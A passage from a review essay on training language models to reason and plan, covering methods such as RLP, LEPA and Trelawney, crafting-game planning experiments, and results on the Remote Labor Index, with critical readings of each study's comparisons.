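In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the text and 0 otherwise. They started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and trained it on 4,428 competition problems with solutions. A smaller model first picked out the tokens that were hard to predict. On the easiest of three sets of test tokens, the original model was 41.6% accurate when it predicted directly, and the trained model was 45.1% accurate when it reasoned first. The original model scored only 3.3% when it tried to reason first, so training partly taught it how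 to reason before predicting at all.

A reward of 0 or 1 is crude, because a good thought often makes the right token more likely without making it the model's choice. *RLP*, from Nvidia, uses the change in probability instead. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define the reward as:

- reward = log p(next token given the text and the thought) − log p₀(next token given the text alone)

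Here p is the current model and p₀ is a slowly updated copy of it that predicts without first generating a thought. Suppose a text contains "37 × 48 = 1776", 1776 is a single token, and the copy gives it a probability of 0.20.

| Thought | Probability of "1776" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 296 + 1480 = 1776 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| This is a multiplication | 0.20 | 0 |
| 286 + 1480 = 1766 | 0.05 | −1.39 |

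The update compares several thoughts at the same point in the text, as GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. A vague thought gets no reward and a wrong calculation is penalized, and no one has to check the arithmetic. But the reward covers only one token, so a thought that sets up the next three paragraphs gets no more reward than one that only identifies the next word.

The method also takes a lot of compute. In the main experiments, the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each to learn from a single token per document. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore compared it with ordinary next-token training that used the same amount of compute. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 34.2% on mathematics and science tests. RLP on 170 million tokens of reasoning-rich text raised this to 43.4%, while next-token training on 6 billion tokens of similar text raised it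 to 38.0%. RLP on ordinary web pages reached 42.1%.

RLP is the clearest of these tests, because neither extra compute nor thinking written by a stronger model explains the gain. It also worked slightly better without the kind of penalty that Han and colleagues thought language models generally needed to prevent gibberish.

### Whether the lead survives later reinforcement learning

A lead after pretraining matters less if ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced the same skills anyway. Ishibashi et al., Wang et al. and Ruan et al. did not test whether it would. The other two papers did, as did *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin et al., 2026), from Meta.

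Tan and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, insert thoughts into web text, then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the result. Next, the Llama model wrote its own thought followed by the next stretch of text. It received a reward if gpt-oss-120b judged that stretch close enough to the original, so a thought could get credit for more than one token. Finally, the researchers trained the model with outcome rewards on about 14,000 mathematics problems.

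The table shows each method's lead over its comparison model in percentage points, averaged over each study's own tests. In the RLP experiments, the later training also included fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

| Method | Comparison | Lead before later training | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 14B | The original model | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1.7B | Next-token training on the same text | 5.2 | 2.6 |
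| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 12B | More next-token training | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, 8B, inserted thoughts | The same amount of raw text | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Tan and colleagues, 8B, both stages | A similar amount of raw text | 23.9 | 21.9 |

Every lead survived later training, but those from RLP shrank. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains "compound" with later training, but only the scores grew, not RLP's margin. The 12-billion-parameter model began at 25% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Ordinary later training raised it to 41% without RLP. Much of RLP's early lead on this test probably came from getting the model to reason before it answered, which later training also teaches. On the science tests where the researchers averaged several sampled answers, the 12-billion-parameter model with RLP finished two points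 behind the one without it.

Dong and colleagues' final lead is about 11 questions on a 200-question test. They also tested a model given next-token training on the same text, but that training lowered its score from 51.2% to 10.7%, so the original model is the fairer comparison.

Tan and colleagues report the largest leads, but their comparison model was unusually weak. Their Llama model solved 1.2% of GSM8K before any additional training, while Wang and colleagues measured 47.0% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt contained worked examples. Tan and colleagues' model seems to have had skills that didn't show without such examples, which left later reinforcement learning with few successes to build on. In addition, a much larger model wrote the thoughts and judged the results.

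When Tan and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, the inserted thoughts alone lowered its average score on five tests from 59.0% to 42.9%, and the reward stage only brought it back to 59.5%. Wang and colleagues also found larger gains for Llama than for Qwen, and suggest that Qwen's pretraining text already contained more reasoning. So the added thinking helps most where it was missing, as the hypothesis predicts, but some developers may already include much of it in their pretraining text.

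Overlap between the stages would also explain why leads can shrink. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found that covering more hard problems in pretraining improved the final model but left less for reinforcement learning to add. The later reinforcement learning in these studies was brief. Tan and colleagues ran 1,000 updates, compared with more than 10,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A longer run might narrow the leads further, or it might reach problems that only the better-prepared models can begin to solve.

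## Whether training on intermediate reasoning improves high-level planning

Most studies of added reasoning judge it by whether final answers improve, which doesn't show whether models plan better. Suppose a model picks a workable approach to half of a set of problems, and each solution takes ten steps that it gets right 90% of the time. It will solve about 17% of the problems (0.5 × 0.9^10). If training raises its reliability on each step to 99%, it will solve about 45%, even though it picks a workable approach no more often than before.

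Researchers therefore need a separate measure of planning. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) divides mathematical problem solving into planning which steps to take, executing them correctly, and verifying the result. Other researchers check plans against formal rules, build artificial worlds in which they control everything a model has seen, or sort the phrases in a model's solutions by whether they express strategy or routine work.

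### Plans that follow the rules but miss the goal

In automated planning, a plan is executable if the rules allow each action when it occurs. It is valid if it also reaches the goal. If the goal is to stack toy blocks into a tower, picking up a block and putting it back on the table is an executable plan but not a valid one.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight kinds of planning problem, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The training plans had 3 to 16 actions. In the basic version, the training data contained only problems and finished plans. Other versions shuffled the sentences in each problem or added reasoning to the plan. One kind of reasoning stated what each action required and changed. Another repeated the goal and counted the remaining steps.

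The tests included plans of 17 to 32 actions and two kinds of problem that the model had never seen:

| Training | Longer plans: executable | Longer plans: valid | New problems: executable | New problems: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished plans | 42.3% | 34.8% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Finished plans, shuffled problems | 48.3% | 35.0% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Shuffled, with requirements and effects | 43.0% | 29.5% | 100% | 0% |
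| Shuffled, with goal and step count | 18.7% | 12.1% | 53.4% | 5.5% |
| Finished plans, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 41.5% | 23.0% | 12.5% |

On familiar problems with plans of familiar length, all these versions produced valid plans at least 96% of the time. On new problems, writing out each action's requirements and effects made every plan executable, but none reached the goal, because the model had not learned which of the allowed actions were useful.

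Counting the remaining steps did even more harm on longer plans, partly because the model tended to guess numbers from the range it had seen in training. To test the role of length, Huang and colleagues supplied the first 15 correct actions of each longer plan and let the model finish it. This raised the share of valid plans from 23.8% to 54.2% for the version trained with both kinds of reasoning, the best result of the versions they compared. Written reasoning was therefore useful when the rest of the plan was no longer than the plans in training.

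They also trained models on plans that contained wrong actions, each followed by a marker and then the right action. These models detected at least 97% of wrong actions in a separate test, but this didn't help them produce more valid plans.

Reinforcement learning was the only method that raised validity on both longer plans and new problems. Its reward was 1 for a valid plan and otherwise depended on the longest unbroken run of actions shared with a reference plan. If the reference is ABCDEFG and the model writes ABBCEFG, the longest shared run is EFG, so the reward is 3/7. Because of this partial credit, the result isn't evidence for pure outcome reward. The model also trained on a tenth of the longer problems. Fine-tuning on those problems raised validity only to 37.7%, so the extra examples don't explain the whole gain.

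### A world of recipes

Men and colleagues, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published a more tightly controlled study in July 2026. They trained models with about 100 million parameters from scratch in a crafting game, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The game's domains are fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. Each has 4,000 items in 200 categories, arranged in five levels. Recipes turn one or two kinds of item into a higher-level item.

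The model gets a target and a starting inventory that includes a few useless items, and it can take at most 20 actions. The prompt doesn't include the recipes, so the model has to rely on what it learned about them in training.

One task is to make a "starquench vial", which belongs to the category Star Elixir. A Star Elixir requires a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, and the model has neither. A Ruby Matrix requires Nymph Gel and Quartz Solution, which the model also lacks. Nymph Gel requires a Mithril Nugget and a Sylph Thread. The model has both, so it starts by combining them. It completes the vial on its fifteenth turn.

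Men and colleagues trained some models to write this reasoning before each action and others to write only the action. The reasoning is a depth-first search through the recipes, and it also predicts what each combination will produce. The researchers call this an internal world model.

The test tasks were short (1 to 5 actions), medium (6 to 8) or long (9 or more). Training on intermediate reasoning raised average success from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks, by 39.3 percentage points on medium tasks and by 45.8 points on long ones. Models that wrote only actions learned faster at first but levelled off at lower accuracy.

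This is good evidence that training on intermediate reasoning can improve planning, in the sense of choosing early steps for the sake of later ones. For example, combining the nugget and the thread is useful only because of the vial, which comes many turns later. However, the models that wrote reasoning could also do more computation during the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal. The models also learned to apply a planning method without having to choose one, because every task used the same strategy of breaking the target down into its ingredients, and the training examples supplied it.

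### From short tasks to long ones

Men and colleagues then varied the length of the training tasks while keeping the number of training updates the same. The table shows the models' pass@8:

| Training tasks | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short, plus 5% of the middle tasks | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| Short and middle, plus 5% of the long tasks | 91.3% | 47.3% | 11.5% |
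| Short and middle, plus half of the long tasks | 98.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

Training on the short tasks taught the models to carry out recipes and to chain up to five of them, but not six. Length itself may be part of the problem, as it was for Huang and colleagues, because a model trained only on short tasks has never had to take more than five actions.

Adding a few longer examples made a large difference, although the exact figures are uncertain. Models trained on all the short and middle tasks succeeded in 87.7% of attempts at middle tasks, but their success rate fell to 41.6% when the researchers added 5% of the long tasks. More relevant examples shouldn't lower success that much, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs. Even so, the rise from 0.8% to 51.9% is unlikely to be due to chance.

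### Poor examples

Bad examples severely hurt performance in this experiment. The good examples contained careful reasoning and correct actions. In the bad ones, the only reasoning was "Direct selection from current inventory", and the actions combined items that produced nothing. In one, this continued until the 20 actions ran out.

With only good examples, models succeeded in 79.3% of attempts, averaged over the three task lengths. The success rate fell to 26.1% when half the examples were poor and to 15.2% when two thirds were. It fell most on longer tasks, because they leave less room for wasted actions. Allowing eight attempts didn't prevent the drop on long tasks.

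These mixtures are extreme, and the mistakes in them don't lead to corrections, unlike the false starts that helped GPT-4o mini with competition problems. In the crafting game, very few successful attempts contained a wrong action, which suggests that the models rarely recovered from one. Men and colleagues recommend adding examples of recovery.

### Feedback from a teacher or from the result

Men and colleagues tested whether further training could repair the models that had learned from poor examples. They compared two methods. GRPO rewarded the model only for making the target. In on-policy distillation, the student made its own attempts, and a teacher model supplied the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens at each point. Training then moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher solved every task, so its feedback was reliable as well as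 very detailed.

Both methods used only alchemy tasks, but the tests covered all three domains:

| Poor examples in earlier training | Further training | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 68.1% | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| Half | Outcome reward on middle tasks | 78.4% | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| Half | Teacher feedback on middle tasks | 80.9% | 33.2% | 10.1% |
| Two thirds | None | 44.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
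| Two thirds | Outcome reward on middle tasks | 44.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Two thirds | Outcome reward on short tasks | 62.4% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Two thirds | Teacher feedback on short tasks | 73.7% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

When half the examples had been poor, outcome reward and teacher feedback worked about equally well. Outcome reward scored higher on pass@8, averaging 55.3% across the three lengths compared with 46.7% for teacher feedback, which made the student's attempts less varied. When two thirds had been poor, training with outcome reward on medium-length tasks produced no improvement because almost every attempt failed. Short tasks gave the model some successes to learn from, so outcome reward worked again, though less well than teacher feedback.

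The training also helped in domains it hadn't covered. Among models that had seen half poor examples, outcome reward on alchemy tasks raised success on middle-length farming tasks from 9.7% to 31.3%. The models couldn't have learned farming recipes from alchemy, so they probably learned to use the careful style of reasoning instead of the shortcut, both of which were in their earlier training. This is an improvement in planning, but it comes from using a known method more often.

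Token-by-token feedback from a teacher can penalize a good plan because the teacher would have chosen another, whereas a reward for the finished item is the same for every successful plan. Men and colleagues tried a second teacher that also solved every task but had learned different recipes, as if one made wool from a lamb and the other from cotton seed. The student succeeded on 13.0% of middle-length alchemy tasks before this training, 42.2% after training with the matching teacher, and 6.1% after training with the other one.

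### Writing an abstract plan first

In mathematics there is no fixed list of recipes, so a model has to work out the approach for itself. Zhang, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan Before Answering*, introduced a method called LEPA that trains a model to write a general plan before it solves a problem. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and repeated this procedure:

1. The model writes a plan that should also apply to similar problems, then a solution that follows it.
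2. If the answer is right, the plan and solution join the training set.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model sees the correct one, considers why the plan failed and writes a new plan. The plan must not contain the answer or any detailed calculation.
4. The model solves the problem again from the new plan. It can revise the plan up to four times.
5. The model trains on the successful plans and solutions.

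In one test problem, two of ten meerkats stand guard each night until every pair has served together exactly once, and the question is how many nights each meerkat sleeps. A model trained without plans correctly counted 45 pairs but then answered 9, the number of nights each meerkat is on guard. The LEPA model planned to subtract each meerkat's guard nights from the total, and correctly answered 36.

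On the MATH competition problems, LEPA scored 30.2%, compared with 28.2% for the best of three methods that trained only on solutions. On three tests of sentence completion, reading and everyday physics, it led by 1.7 to 4.8 points. Several variants help to explain the gain on MATH:

| What the model trained on | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Solutions only | 28.2% |
| Solutions with meaningless extra tokens | 28.3% |
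| Wrong solutions followed by correct ones | 27.8% |
| Very long solutions | 25.4% |
| Revised solutions, without plans | 24.3% |
| Plans and solutions, without revision | 28.8% |
| Revised plans and solutions (LEPA) | 30.2% |

Extra length doesn't account for LEPA's advantage, because three other ways of making responses longer did no better than ordinary solutions. The low score for revised solutions without plans is less informative than it looks, because a model that has seen the correct answer can attach it to faulty reasoning and then train on the result. Comparing unrevised plans with ordinary solutions avoids this problem. In that comparison, the plans added only 0.6 points on MATH, but 2.4 and 3.4 points on the reading and physics tests. In mathematics, then, most of the benefit seems to have come from revising the plans.

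Zhang and colleagues scored only final answers, so they didn't establish whether the plans improved. In their own example of a revision, the new plan hardly changed the approach but prevented a slip in execution. The problem was to simplify √(15 − 6√6) + √(15 + 6√6), which equals 6. The first plan was little more than advice to analyse the problem carefully, and the model wrongly simplified both roots to 3 + √6. The revised plan told it to simplify each root separately and consider the signs, after which it got 3 − √6 for the first root and the right answer overall.

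### Moving the future into the training text

Plans can be taken from existing text instead of written by the model, since the later parts of a text show where the earlier parts were heading. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Trelawney, which copies a piece of later text to an earlier point and encloses it in special markers. Half of the training examples were unchanged. Training was ordinary next-token prediction, except that it ignored errors in predicting the opening marker.

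In a star graph, the first step of a path such as 4, 8, 2, 7 is hard to predict. An altered example might read 4, [2], 8, 2, 7, where the brackets stand for the markers. The model then has to predict the 2 before the 8, which is easier because 2 is only one link from the target, 7.

After normal training, a Llama model with one billion parameters did no better than guessing. After training with Trelawney, it solved every test graph that had paths of length five, even with 20 branches. It wrote nothing between the markers, so the altered examples had improved its ability to plan without writing out intermediate steps. On paths of length ten, it still did no better than guessing when it wrote the path directly, but it reached 91% accuracy when it first wrote a subgoal of its own. A three-billion-parameter version solved the graphs with these longer paths without writing a subgoal.

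Trelawney added no information to the finished paths. It only changed the order in which the model had to predict them.

### Training on search traces

Thankaraj and colleagues also applied the method to text that already recorded a search. Each training example included the successive states of Tarjan's algorithm, a depth-first search that finds groups of nodes in a graph that can all reach one another. On graphs of size 15, a model trained normally on these traces had 27% accuracy. Copying one randomly chosen later state to a point near the start of the text raised accuracy to 47.6%, or 51.2% when the model first predicted a later state for itself. Always copying the first state that differed from the starting state raised it only to 31%.

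So training on a complete record of a search doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to carry it out, as Saparov and colleagues also found. Better performance doesn't prove that the model has learned the search either, because training on Stechly and colleagues' mismatched maze logs also improved performance. The crafting game is the clearest case of search text improving planning, but the model there had also memorized the recipes that the search relied on.

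Trelawney had mixed results on children's stories. When the researchers specified a sentence that should appear later in the story, GPT-4 preferred the Trelawney model's stories to those of a normally trained model prompted with examples 76.5% of the time. When they gave neither model a goal sentence, GPT-4 preferred the Trelawney model's stories only 40.4% of the time. The training made the model better at working towards a goal that someone else chose, but there was no sign that it chose better goals itself.

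### Does strategy become the bottleneck?

A model that constantly makes arithmetic mistakes gains little from a better strategy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that outcome reward first makes models reliable at routine steps, after which strategy becomes the main limit on performance.

To test this, the researchers collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped them by meaning. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, assuming that strategic language recurs across many problems. The remaining phrases included "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". They called the tokens in these phrases planning tokens and all others execution tokens.

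Early in GRPO training, the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens. After that, their strategic phrases grew more varied as accuracy and response length increased. The first phase was short or absent in stronger models, which presumably already had reliable routine skills. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the causes of failed attempts. In all the models they examined this way, planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors.

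They then changed GRPO to favour planning tokens, and called the new method HICRA. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. In their version of GRPO, each token gets an advantage of 0.75 in a successful attempt and −0.25 in a failed one. HICRA raises the advantage of planning tokens by a fifth of its absolute value, to 0.90 and −0.20.

This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 24.9% to 31.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 83.0% to 89.0% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved on four tests but did slightly worse on two, including the 2024 AIME.

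The improvement suggests that these tokens matter, but the evidence that models choose better strategies is indirect. A model could use a greater variety of strategic phrases and still choose a bad plan. The classification of errors is more direct evidence, although it relies on GPT-4o to judge whether a failed solution had a bad plan or a good plan carried out badly.

*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* concludes nearly the opposite, that GRPO affects execution more than planning. It found that even a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could find an approach to most MATH-500 problems, which leaves little room for better plans to raise its score. It also measures planning by whether the model can lay out the steps of a solution, while the other study looks at phrases that signal a change of direction. Neither result shows what happens on problems where finding the approach is the hard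 part.

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) measures planning more directly, though only in transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters, by scoring the correctness of each planning step before and after GRPO. On hard multiplication problems of a kind it had trained on, one 16-million-parameter model's score rose from 79.6% to 85.1%. On harder problems outside its training range, the same model's score fell from 75.2% to 44.8%. Most of the other models changed little on unfamiliar problems. Outcome reward improved planning on the kinds of problems the models had trained on, but it did not make them better planners in general.

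### The Remote Labor Index

Large commercial models have meanwhile become much better at finishing long pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 running at high effort.

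The index scores finished projects, so a higher score does not prove that one kind of training has solved planning. An agent can fail because it chose a poor approach, misread the client's instructions, used a tool badly or made a mistake near the end, and progress on any of these raises the score.

The agents also differ in much more than their supervision. Developers change the model's size, pretraining text, worked examples and reinforcement learning, often all at once. The software around the model matters too. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, reports that the same model can complete longer tasks with better software for managing its memory, running its tools and recovering from errors. According to the survey, it is still unclear how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from this software.

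The survey also found that a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by adding feedback on intermediate steps. Such feedback could plausibly have contributed to the rise on the index, but the survey doesn't show how much. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%, and even the gap between these models and Fable 5.2 can't be attributed to a single cause. To isolate the effect of feedback, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different kinds of feedback, then give them the same projects, tools and computing budget.
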